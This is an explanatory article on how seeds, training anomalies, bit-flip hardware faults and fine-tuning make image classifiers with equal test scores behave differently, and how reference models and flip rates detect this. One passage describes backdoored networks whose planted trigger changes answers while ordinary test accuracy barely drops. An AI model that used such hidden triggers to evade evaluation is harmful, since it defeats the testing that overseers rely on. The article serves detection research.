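# How small training anomalies and later fine-tuning make an image classifier untrustworthy, and what it takes to detect them

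## What does it mean for a changed network to look the same?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "harmonica". Its behaviour depends on numbers, often millions of them, that a training procedure sets by making repeated small corrections on a collection of labelled pictures. A fault in that procedure, a few odd pictures or a later round of training can change those numbers. Engineers usually check a classifier by counting how many pictures from a separate labelled collection it gets right. That count can stay almost the same even when the classifier's answers for hundreds of individual pictures change.

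Much of the research on such hidden changes uses convolutional neural networks. These dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020, and another design, the transformer, has taken over since 2021 (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025, *Image Classification with CNNs*, Stanford lecture).

### From pixels to class scores

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers. The Stanford lecture's example image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. A filter is a smaller block of numbers, called weights. The lecture's example filter measures 5 × 5 × 3, so it has 75 weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, sums the products and adds one more adjustable number, the bias. The resulting number tends to be large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern.

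The network then slides the filter across the whole image. A filter five pixels wide fits into a 32-pixel row in 32 − 5 + 1 = 28 positions, so the output is a 28 × 28 grid called an activation map. Six filters produce six maps and together form one convolutional layer with 6 × 76 = 456 adjustable numbers. The next layer applies its own filters to these six maps. Between layers, the network applies a non-linear function, most often max(0, x), which replaces negative values with zero. Without it, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation. Many networks also include pooling layers, which replace each small neighbourhood of a map with a summary such as its largest value (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

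Filters in the first layer often end up matching edges and colour contrasts. Deeper ones match larger structures; *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) gives car headlights as an example. The numbers the layers produce for an image are its activations. They change with every image, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

At the end sits the classification layer, which combines the remaining numbers into one score $s_k$ for each label $k$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

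$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The network's answer is the label with the highest probability, which leaves out the probabilities themselves. A picture with 51% for "cat" and 49% for "dog" gets the same answer as one with 99% and 1%, though a far smaller change in the weights would switch the first picture's answer to "dog".

### Training, the seed and the test set

The weights start out as random numbers. Training adjusts them to reduce a quantity called the loss, usually the average of $-\log p$ over the training images, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent, which Farhadi and Pratt (2024) set out as a loop of four steps. The program draws a small batch of images (32, 64 and 128 are common sizes, according to Maji and Gan (2026)) and runs it through the network to get the loss. It then works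 backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Finally it moves every weight a little way downhill:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \,\nabla_w L$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The loop repeats many thousands of times.

The random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines a network's initial weights and the order of the training images, so changing the seed produces a different network. But fixing the seed does not always reproduce the same network. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and held the initial weights, the image order and everything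 else constant. The networks were identical when trained on ordinary processors, but on graphics processors, the usual hardware for training, their weights diverged within 100 steps and the finished networks gave different answers on 3.7% of the test images.

A network can score well on its training images by memorizing them, so engineers hold back some images as a test set. Accuracy is the share of the test set that the network classifies correctly. The best-known benchmark comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the internet. It has 1.2 million training images, 1,000 classes and a separate test set, according to Reza's course notes on the ImageNet challenge.

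One component, batch normalization, complicates the picture of a network as a set of weights. It rescales the values passing through a layer by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. During training, the network computes both from the current batch. In use there is usually no batch, so the network falls back on running averages that it stored during training. Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, write the update for the mean as

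$$\mu_{\text{stored}} \leftarrow \lambda\,\mu_{\text{stored}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

with a matching rule for the variance. Gradient descent never touches these stored values, and yet they affect every answer. In one experiment Wu and Johnson took a network that had trained with very small normalization batches, left its weights alone and recomputed only the stored averages. Its error fell from 35.5% to 32.0%. The averages also have a short memory. PyTorch, a widely used software library, gives each new batch a weight of 0.1 by default, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0.9$. At that setting the latest 44 batches make up 99% of the stored value, so a brief run of odd images at the end of training can largely overwrite it.

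### Kinds of change and ways of checking

A training anomaly is an irregularity in the training data, computation or settings, such as a corrupted batch or a missing class of images, that makes the network differ from what the same procedure normally produces. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network on new data. It is usually deliberate but may have unintended side effects.

Both differ from distribution shift, in which the network stays the same and the images change. The PACS benchmark, for example, has images of the same seven classes in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Using a network trained on the photographs to classify the sketches is a case of distribution shift. The distinction matters because the usual test set resembles the training data, so a test made of photographs will not detect a change to the network that affects only its answers to sketches.

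To call a network abnormal one needs something normal to hold it against. A reference model is a network that engineers know or assume to be normal. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, used twelve, all copies of a popular 50-layer design, ResNet-50, which they trained on ImageNet with the same settings and different seeds. Variation among the twelve counts as normal, and a suspect network has to fall outside it. (A flaw common to all twelve would count as normal too.)

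There are broadly two ways to compare networks. In inspection, a person or a program judges a network by its weights, its activations or visualizations of them. Measurement means scoring the network's answers on many chosen inputs.

### Counting the answers that change

The simplest measurement on two networks is their disagreement rate, the share of inputs to which they give different answers. For networks $f$ and $g$ and images $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

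$$D(f,g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i) \neq g(x_i)\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Some researchers call the same quantity churn. It has a practical attraction, which Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, point out: nobody has to label the images or have access to the weights.

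Disagreement does not show which network was right. If the images do have correct labels $y_i$, one can separate changes for the worse from changes for the better. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call an image a negative flip if the old network classified it correctly and the new one gets it wrong. A positive flip goes the other way. The two rates are

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f_{\text{old}}(x_i) = y_i,\; f_{\text{new}}(x_i) \neq y_i\right]$$

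$$\text{PFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f_{\text{old}}(x_i) \neq y_i,\; f_{\text{new}}(x_i) = y_i\right]$$

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images. The old network gets 9,500 of them right and the new one gets 9,520. The new network misclassifies 300 images that the old one got right (negative flips) and correctly classifies 320 that the old one got wrong (positive flips).

| | New network right | New network wrong | Total |
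|---|---|---|---|
| Old network right | 9,200 | 300 | 9,500 |
| Old network wrong | 320 | 180 | 500 |
| Total | 9,520 | 480 | 10,000 |

Accuracy rises from 95.0% to 95.2% on 10,000 images, but 300 of the new network's 480 mistakes are on images the old network got right. Another 320 images go from wrong to right, so the two networks disagree on at least 620 images, or 6.2%. Both networks are wrong on another 180 images, and the disagreement rate could reach 8.0% if they give different wrong labels for all of them.

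The score hides this because the 9,200 images that both networks get right drop out when one accuracy is subtracted from the other:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{new}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{old}} = \text{PFR} - \text{NFR}$$

So the change in accuracy gives the gap between the two rates and leaves their size almost open. Scores of 9,500 and 9,520 are consistent with no negative flips and 20 positive ones. They are equally consistent with 480 negative flips and 500 positive ones. (Whether a gain of 20 images is more than luck is a separate, statistical matter.)

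Real networks behave much like the invented pair. Yan and colleagues trained one design twice on ImageNet and got nearly identical error rates, 30.24% and 30.29%, but the negative flip rate was 6.44%. Negative flips also occur when accuracy improves. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that added new classes. Error on the original classes fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the test images for those classes still flipped from right to wrong. *ELODI* (2022), a paper on reducing negative flips, notes that they typically include mistakes the new network makes with high confidence.

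Nothing had gone wrong in either of Yan and colleagues' two training runs, so flips alone are not evidence of damage. Ordinary training can produce many networks that score equally but behave differently elsewhere, which is called underspecification. One possible rule of thumb for how much disagreement is normal comes from Jiang and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 and two other collections of small images, they found that two runs of the same recipe disagree about as often as either one errs. When only the seed differed, the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. By that rule, the invented pair, with errors near 5%, should disagree on about 4–5% of images, and a disagreement rate of 6.2% or more would be grounds for a closer look.

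The rule does not seem to generalize well, though. On ImageNet, Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured 15.2% disagreement between runs with a 24% error rate, and two larger networks in Yan and colleagues' study, each with a 21.7% error rate, disagreed on only 10.4% of images. It seems safer to train several reference models on the task and measure how much they disagree.

### The claim that only measurement reveals the change

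The claim that only extensive measurement reveals such changes is a strong one. It needs evidence that inspection misses them and separate evidence that measurement finds them.

Inspection plausibly fails in its crudest form, a direct comparison of weights. Two normal runs with different seeds can end up with very different weights, so a difference proves little. For pictures of a network's inner workings, there is direct evidence. Denain and Steinhardt tried five visualization methods and found that they pick out starkly abnormal networks but miss many subtler cases. Their result covers five methods, but the word "only" in the claim covers every possible internal check, including automated ones, so a single check that worked reliably would refute it.

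Even if every form of inspection failed to detect a change, measurement might fail too. Some of Denain and Steinhardt's networks contained a backdoor, a planted rule that changes the answer only when a particular pattern, the trigger, is present in the image. These networks lost at most one percentage point of accuracy on the usual held-out images, but their accuracy was close to zero on images with the trigger. Testing them on ten times as many ordinary photographs would not have exposed the backdoor, because none would have contained the trigger.

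## Why can networks with the same test score behave differently?

Ordinary training can produce two networks that have the same test score but classify some images differently, even if nobody planted a backdoor in either. A test score is an average over images that resemble the training images, and many different sets of weights can produce the same average.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives an example. In many photograph collections, cars appear in cities and birds in nature. A network could label such pictures by the object's shape or by the background, and either rule would get nearly all of them right. The two rules give different answers only for pictures like a bird in a street. If the collection has no such pictures, a test set from the same source cannot show which rule the network follows.

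### Many solutions to one training problem

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many networks that do about equally well on held-out data of the training kind. Write $R(f)$ for the average loss of network $f$ on such data. With a small tolerance $\epsilon$, the networks that the procedure cannot tell apart form the set

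$$\mathcal{F}^* = \left\{ f : R(f) \le \min_g R(g) + \epsilon \right\}$$

Training produces one of the networks that reach the same test score, and incidental choices such as the random seed determine which one. This is harmless as long as all of these networks behave alike wherever engineers use them.

Other kinds of models have this problem too. D'Amour and colleagues first demonstrate it with a standard model of an epidemic, which has two unknowns: $\beta$, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and $D$, the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 5$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early counts equally well. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the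 population infected at once, and the second with about 15%. When a program fits the model to early data, which pair it finds depends on its starting guess for $D$.

Neural networks often have more adjustable numbers than training examples, which creates even more ways to fit the same data. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed. For two such networks with indistinguishable error on ordinary data, they worked out a small shift of the inputs that tripled the error of one and barely affected the other.

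Underspecification is easy to confuse with a flaw that comes from the training data. The paper gives an example of such a flaw in a convolutional network for diagnosing skin lesions. Doctors had drawn surgical ink around lesions they judged cancerous, and the network came to rely on the ink. The ink is a spurious cue because it was correlated with the diagnosis in the training photographs but does not make a lesion cancerous. It also carried information about the doctors' judgment, so a network that made the fewest possible errors on those photographs would have to use it. Retraining with a new seed would therefore reproduce the flaw, and fixing it requires different data.

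An underspecified procedure returns networks that have a flaw to different degrees. Retraining several times can therefore help with the diagnosis. If every copy does equally badly on some new kind of image, the likely culprit is the data. If some copies do much worse than others, the procedure is underspecified. (Both can happen at once.)

Teney and colleagues conclude that, without some further assumption, ordinary test accuracy cannot identify the network that will do best on other kinds of image. They also point out that changing the seed does not always produce significantly different networks. To get more variety, they trained several networks together and added a penalty that grows when two networks' outputs are sensitive to the same pixel changes in a training image. This pushes the networks to use different features of the image. Experiments that vary only the seed, as most of those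 below do, probably understate how many different solutions fit the data.

### Fifty networks from one recipe

To see how much real training leaves undetermined, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a much larger convolutional network, Big Transfer (BiT), on ImageNet. All 30 started from the same weights, pretrained on a very large image collection, but differed in the fine-tuning seed and in how the program drew the new starting weights.

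Every copy then went through stress tests, which use images chosen to probe a particular ability. ImageNet-C contains the ordinary ImageNet test pictures with artificial damage, such as pixelation or simulated snow. The figures here are for the most severe level of damage. ObjectNet contains new photographs of familiar kinds of object in varied settings and arrangements. The table gives the copies' mean accuracy, with the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a copy from the mean) in parentheses.

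| Test images | 50 ResNet-50s | 30 BiT networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet-C, pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet-C, contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ImageNet-C, motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet-C, brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

All the copies lose accuracy on damaged images, but the variation in how much they lose points to underspecification. The ResNet-50s' accuracy varies about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy two standard deviations above the mean gets about 24.5% of the pixelated images right and a copy two below gets about 15%, although their ImageNet scores are nearly the same. The effect depends heavily on the kind of damage. For brightness, the spread is only two or three times that on ordinary images.

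The engineer also could not have used the ImageNet score to choose a good copy. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between a copy's accuracy on ordinary images and its accuracy on any of the damaged ones. With samples of 50 and 30 copies, they could have missed a modest correlation but would have seen a strong one.

The effect was smaller on ObjectNet. The standard deviation of the copies' scores was about twice as large as on ImageNet pictures of the 113 classes the two collections share for ResNet-50, and five times as large for BiT. To test whether chance could explain this, D'Amour and colleagues compared the spread with what they would expect if errors fell among the copies at random. On ordinary ImageNet pictures the spread was consistent with chance (p = 0.203 for ResNet-50 and 0.474 for BiT), but on ObjectNet it was clearly larger (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001), so some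 copies really were better than others at recognizing these objects.

The networks also disagreed more often on ObjectNet. Two ResNet-50s disagreed on 16.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, 24.5% of those from the shared classes and 50.9% of ObjectNet pictures. For BiT, the figures were 6.4%, 9.4% and 25.3%. Some of that rise is expected, because a ResNet-50 gets about three-quarters of ObjectNet wrong, and two networks that are both wrong can give any of hundreds of different wrong labels. The comparison with random errors is better evidence that the copies differ in quality.

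### Retinas and skin

D'Amour and colleagues did the same with two medical classifiers designed for real use. The first detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies of this classifier that differed only in their random starting values for fine-tuning, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. They scored each copy by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one.

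The ten scores varied more for the new camera than on the standard test set. The difference in spread was significant (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007) even after allowing for the new camera's smaller sample, 287 pictures against 3,712, which would by itself make the scores more scattered. The paper also compares the calibration of two of the copies, meaning how well a network's stated probabilities match the real frequency of disease. Their calibration was nearly identical on the four familiar camera types and clearly different on the new one. A hospital that ran only the standard test before buying the new camera would not have found this difference.

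The evidence from the second classifier, which identifies skin conditions, is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues again used ten copies and split the test set by skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. To judge whether accuracy within a skin type varied unusually between copies, they compared the variation with what they found after shuffling the skin-type labels many times.

| Skin type | Test images | p-value |
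|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only the type IV result stands out. If the seed had no effect, four independent tests would still have about an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower, and the paper describes these results as exploratory. They don't establish that the seed affects accuracy by skin type, but they are a reason to check it for each finished network.

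### How a minute disturbance grows

A new seed replaces every starting weight, so the finished networks might be expected to differ. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, looked for the smallest change that would have the same effect. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 with all randomness fixed, so that a repeat run would give an identical result. Then they trained it again after changing one starting weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the computer's number format allows, which could turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313.

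After one epoch (one pass through the training images), the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points. The gap was 2.33 points after two epochs and 10.42 after three, with one network at 41.27% and the other at 30.85%. By the end of training, after 500 epochs, the gap had almost closed, with the original network at 90.0% and the altered one at 90.12%.

Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment 100 times, altering one randomly chosen weight each time, and the trained networks still disagreed with one another on an average of 10.6% of test images. The figure was 10.7% for networks that differed in every source of randomness at once (starting weights, image order, random cropping and flipping of the images, and rounding on the graphics processor).

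The altered weight slightly changes the scores for the first batch, and with them the gradient, so every other weight takes a slightly different step. Those differences change the gradient for the next batch in turn, and so they compound. This does not happen in a network with a single linear layer, where all minima of the loss are equally low. When Summers and Dinneen altered one weight in such a network, training stayed almost the same and no test answer changed. The instability returned when they added a single hidden layer.

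This also explains why all the sources of randomness had such similar effects. Anything that changes even one weight early on sets off the same process, so a rounding error has about as much effect as redrawing all the starting weights. It would also explain why the networks of Bhojanapalli and colleagues diverged on graphics processors even though the seed was fixed.

Other experiments mostly support the finding. On ImageNet, 18-layer networks disagreed on 20.6% of images after a one-bit change and on 20.7% with all sources of randomness. The one-bit change had a weaker effect on MNIST, an easy handwritten-digit dataset, where networks disagreed on 0.30% of images, against 0.56% with all sources. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, replicated the result on CIFAR-10 by multiplying one random weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the altered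 and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of images, against 5.19% for networks trained with different seeds. In short training runs, changing the single weight had less effect than changing the seed, with disagreement of 7.0–7.5% against about 8.5%.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measures disagreement among near-equally accurate models on two datasets and identifies the starting weights as the dominant source. Training length may partly explain why the sources of randomness were unequal, since Jordan found that they have separate, partial effects in short runs and become interchangeable only in long ones. This matters little here because a normal training procedure varies all of them.

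### Nudging one of two identical networks

Disagreement rates show that networks end up different, but not when in training they part. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, investigated the timing with what they call a spawn-and-perturb experiment:

1. Choose a starting network, with either random or pretrained weights.
2. Train it up to a chosen moment $t$.
3. Make two copies and add a small disturbance of known size to the weights of one.
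4. Train both copies to the end with the same batches, in the same order, with every computation reproducible.
5. Measure how far apart they have ended up.

Everything after the split is identical, so only the disturbance can cause a difference. Its size is relative to the network's weights at random initialization, so 0.01 means about 1% of the size of those weights.

The main measure in step 5 is the loss barrier. Call the final weights of the two copies $w$ and $w'$. One can mix them in any proportion $\alpha$, weight by weight, and compute the training loss $L$ of the mixture. The barrier is

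$$B = \max_{0<\alpha<1} \Big[ L\big(\alpha w + (1-\alpha) w'\big) - \alpha L(w) - (1-\alpha) L(w') \Big]$$

The last two terms give the loss expected if it changed at a constant rate from one copy to the other. If both copies have a loss of 0.13 and the worst mixture has a loss of 0.93, the barrier is 0.80. A barrier of zero means the two copies lie in the same "basin", a region where the loss stays low all the way between them. A high barrier means the copies are separate solutions and a mixture of the two does not work.

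With a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, disturbing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same small disturbances did much less when Kwok and colleagues applied them only 0.5% of the way through training (step 125 of 25,000). Halfway through, only a very large disturbance, about 10% of the size of the starting weights, affected the barrier.

Two networks can have a high barrier between them and still compute the same function. Swapping two filters in a layer, together with the matching weights in the next layer, changes the order of the weights but not the network's outputs. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered the filters of one copy to match the other as closely as possible, and the barriers did not shrink. This suggests that the copies do compute different things, though the matching method is approximate, so the result is not conclusive. The comparison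 with chaos is also limited, because the gap in a simple chaotic system grows exponentially, and neither the barrier nor the distance between the weights did so here.

Summers and Dinneen also trained networks identically for some time before letting randomness in. Even after 50 identical epochs out of 500, the final accuracies varied almost as much as if the runs had differed from the start. This doesn't necessarily contradict the short sensitive phase, because Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network only once, whereas Summers and Dinneen let random variation continue to the end. Kwok and colleagues also note that two networks with no barrier between them can still give different answers on individual images. An anomaly late in training may therefore leave a network in the same basin as its normally trained counterparts and still change some of its answers.

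Pretrained networks were far more stable than freshly initialized ones. Kwok and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, then disturbed one of two copies and fine-tuned both on CIFAR-10. For disturbances up to 1%, the barrier was zero to two decimal places. When they pretrained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, it was at most 0.01. Copies that had completed only 0.24% of their pretraining behaved much more like freshly initialized networks. Even in the stable cases, the two copies' final weights were far apart, and the distance was almost the same whether the disturbance was 0.001% or 1%, so the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how large the disturbance was.

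Pretraining reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. The BiT networks of D'Amour and colleagues all started from the same pretrained weights and still disagreed on a quarter of ObjectNet images. Kwok and colleagues ran the same experiment on language models and found that longer pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable.

### Lucky seeds and finite test sets

If a single bit can redirect training, some seeds might give better networks than others. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) tried 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10. The worst network scored 89.01% and the best 90.83%. With 50 seeds on ImageNet, starting from pretrained networks, the gap between best and worst was slightly under half a percentage point. Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Researchers have published papers based on improvements no larger than these gaps.

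Jordan tested that conclusion and found it mostly wrong. The main experiment trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 or 64 epochs, with 60,000 runs at each length. After 64 epochs the average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some networks were really better, those that did well on one half should also do well on the other, but the top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points.

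Networks with the same test score can behave differently because they make nearly independent errors. Of the 60,000 networks, 36.2% classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If success on one image were independent of success on the other, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of networks would have got both right. The actual figure was 21.83%. Only five of the roughly 50 million possible pairs of test images deviated from this rule by more than two percentage points.

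So each network's score works like the outcome of 10,000 tosses of differently weighted coins. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that misclassify image $i$, and $n$ the number of test images. With independent errors, the variance of the test score (the square of its standard deviation) would be

$$V_{\text{indep}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i (1-\varepsilon_i)$$

For the 64-epoch runs this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. Only the excess reflects real differences in quality, by which Jordan means accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. The estimate is

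$$\sigma^2_{\text{real}} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left( V_{\text{observed}} - V_{\text{indep}} \right)$$

The result is a real standard deviation of 0.033 points. A thousand 18-layer networks on ImageNet gave almost the same figure, 0.034, although their observed scores had a standard deviation of 0.118. By this account Picard's lucky seeds were mostly lucky in their test images. (Some of the spread may have been genuine, since Picard's 10,000 runs were short, about 30 seconds each, and Jordan found real differences between networks that had not trained for long enough.)

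Jordan also traced the noise to a property that Jiang and colleagues had used to explain their rule about disagreement. Among images that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% really are cats. In a two-class task, this property implies that when real differences between runs are negligible, the variance of the test score is the error rate divided by $2n$, where $n$ is the number of test images. With a 5% error rate and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.16 points. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it fitted almost perfectly. Training therefore normally produces some variation in the score, which doesn't by itself indicate a fault.

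### When the differences are real

This reassurance has two exceptions that matter for detecting damage. The first is unstable or unfinished training. After only 4 epochs, Jordan's networks had a real standard deviation of 0.52 points. Doubling the learning rate from its best value, 0.5, to 1.0 raised the observed standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but Jordan estimated that the real variance increased fivefold. Fine-tuning the language model BERT-large was so erratic that the real standard deviation reached 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base.

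The other exception is distribution shift. Jordan tested the thousand ImageNet networks on four other image collections. ImageNet-V2 is an attempt to collect the same kind of photographs again, while the other three were designed to differ from the training images.

| Test images | Real standard deviation between runs, in points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
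| ImageNet-R | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

The real spread in accuracy between runs is more than seven times as large on sketches as on ordinary photographs. Jordan estimates that 50 runs will on average include a pair whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than one percentage point. Runs that did better on one kind of unfamiliar image did not generally do better on another. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch explained 14% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-R, which also contains many sketch-like pictures, but essentially none of the variation on ObjectNet.

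Jordan's results agree closely with those of D'Amour and colleagues, though the two may seem to conflict. Both found that the spread on ordinary ImageNet pictures was consistent with chance and that the spread on ObjectNet was not. Jordan adds a way to remove the noise and uses many more runs.

Both findings are compatible with high disagreement between copies. On ordinary photographs, the negative and positive flips between two copies nearly cancel, as they did in Yan and colleagues' pair of ImageNet runs. They need not cancel on sketches or pixelated photographs, because training optimizes accuracy on ordinary photographs. This brings all the copies to nearly the same accuracy on those photographs, but not necessarily on sketches.

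Researchers don't yet know why the spread appears exactly where the images change. Jordan sees support for a theory by Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry (2024), who studied a much simpler classifier. In their analysis, the classifier's answers depend more on its random starting weights when images fall outside the range of the training data. That would fit the ImageNet results, but it is still a theory about a simple model.

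On ordinary images, normal networks differ so little in true accuracy that even a small real drop is suspicious, if there are enough test images to detect it. On unfamiliar images, normal networks vary more, and how much they vary depends on the kind of image. Every stress test given to a suspect network therefore has to be run on a set of reference models too. A network that scores two points below one reference model on pixelated photographs could be normal.

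### Newer networks

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have extended these results to newer designs, and they mostly agree. *GRAIN* (2026), a paper on a training method meant to reduce variation between runs, also tests three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. When the training data had equal numbers of images per class, variation between runs was negligible for all four, as Jordan would predict. When class sizes were unequal in training but equal in the test, variation was largest for the transformer and stayed modest for the convolutional networks. This mismatch is a mild form of distribution shift, so the result also fits Jordan's exception.

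In the largest of the new studies, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on five collections of medical images, including X-rays, blood cells and breast ultrasounds. The designs included ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and GC ViT, a vision transformer. For each combination of design and collection, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiment, which used 1,000 networks, all but two were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best copy in their group.

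Individual patients could still get different answers depending on the copy. The share of images on which the 50 copies were not unanimous ranged from 1.2%, for ConvNeXt on blood cells, to 50%, for an EfficientNet on breast ultrasounds. These figures are not comparable with the disagreement rates above, because an image counts even if only one of the 50 copies differs from the rest. The copies' accuracies were statistically indistinguishable, but their equality is less firmly established than in Jordan's experiments. In one ultrasound group the accuracies differed by up to 16 points, a gap that only a small test set would fail to detect.

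Lockfisch and colleagues also found that larger networks disagreed less only where they were more accurate. On breast ultrasounds, a larger EfficientNet raised accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all the networks agreed rose by 12.8 points. On X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate, and the share barely changed.

Variation between seeds also means that a claim that one medical-imaging model beats another needs stronger evidence than the usual statistical comparison requires, as *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows using simulations.

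Le and Cao (2026) challenge Jordan's reassurance more sharply in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They measured certified robustness, the share of images for which a program can prove that no change of up to $\epsilon$ in each pixel value would alter the network's answer. Ten small networks trained on MNIST had a mean accuracy of 99.468%, with a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. At $\epsilon = 0.007$, their mean certified robustness was 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. More test data makes the spread in accuracy disappear, but Le and Cao doubt that it would do the same for certified robustness.

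Their own split test on MNIST supports their claim. They checked 100 images per network, and the networks with many robustness proofs on the first 50 images also had many on the other 50, with a correlation above 0.96. This means the networks really differ in how robust they can be shown to be, whereas Jordan found the opposite for accuracy. On a second task, spotting frost in pictures of Mars's surface, the correlation was as low as 0.31, so a network's rank depended much more on the choice of images.

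The MNIST spread is probably large partly because of the set-up. Le and Cao stopped each run once it reached 99.4% test accuracy, which keeps the accuracies close together and may leave the runs at different stages of training. They also report the spread at the value of $\epsilon$ where it is largest. Mean certified robustness falls from 81.6% at $\epsilon = 0.006$ to 22.3% at 0.008, so a slight difference in how much disturbance two networks can withstand becomes a large difference in score. The program had five minutes per image, so a missing proof does not always mean that a harmful change exists. Still, the spread was at least 20 points at all three values of $\epsilon$, hundreds of times the spread in accuracy.

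## Which small training anomalies escape the usual checks?

Engineers usually watch the loss and accuracy on the training images during a training run, then score the finished network on the test set. An anomaly can get past both checks if its effect is no larger than the normal variation between random seeds, or if it changes the network's answers only for kinds of image that are in neither the training set nor the test set. Hardware faults, bugs in the training program and odd training images can all go unnoticed in these ways.

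### One flipped bit

A chip can compute a wrong result without reporting any error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (He, 2023) studied its effect on training by simulating more than 2.9 million faults. Each experiment flipped one bit for one clock cycle, at a random place in the chip and a random point in training, then let training continue for up to twice its normal length. Most experiments trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, including four versions of an 18-layer ResNet.

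The chip was modeled on NVDLA, an Nvidia design whose circuit plans are public. Simulating every circuit for a million experiments would have taken 46,000 years by He's estimate. The experiments avoided this by working out which numbers in a layer each kind of flip would corrupt, then corrupting those numbers in ordinary training software. When checked against about 11,000 full circuit simulations, this method corrupted the same numbers every time.

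Between 82.3% and 90.3% of the faults, depending on the network, did not significantly change the final accuracy. In most of these runs, accuracy ended slightly higher than without the fault, perhaps because a little noise reduces memorization. The other 9.7–17.7% had unexpected outcomes, but some of these runs failed visibly when a number became infinite or undefined, so the range overstates the hidden damage. The remaining cases are of four kinds, which He calls latent outcomes.

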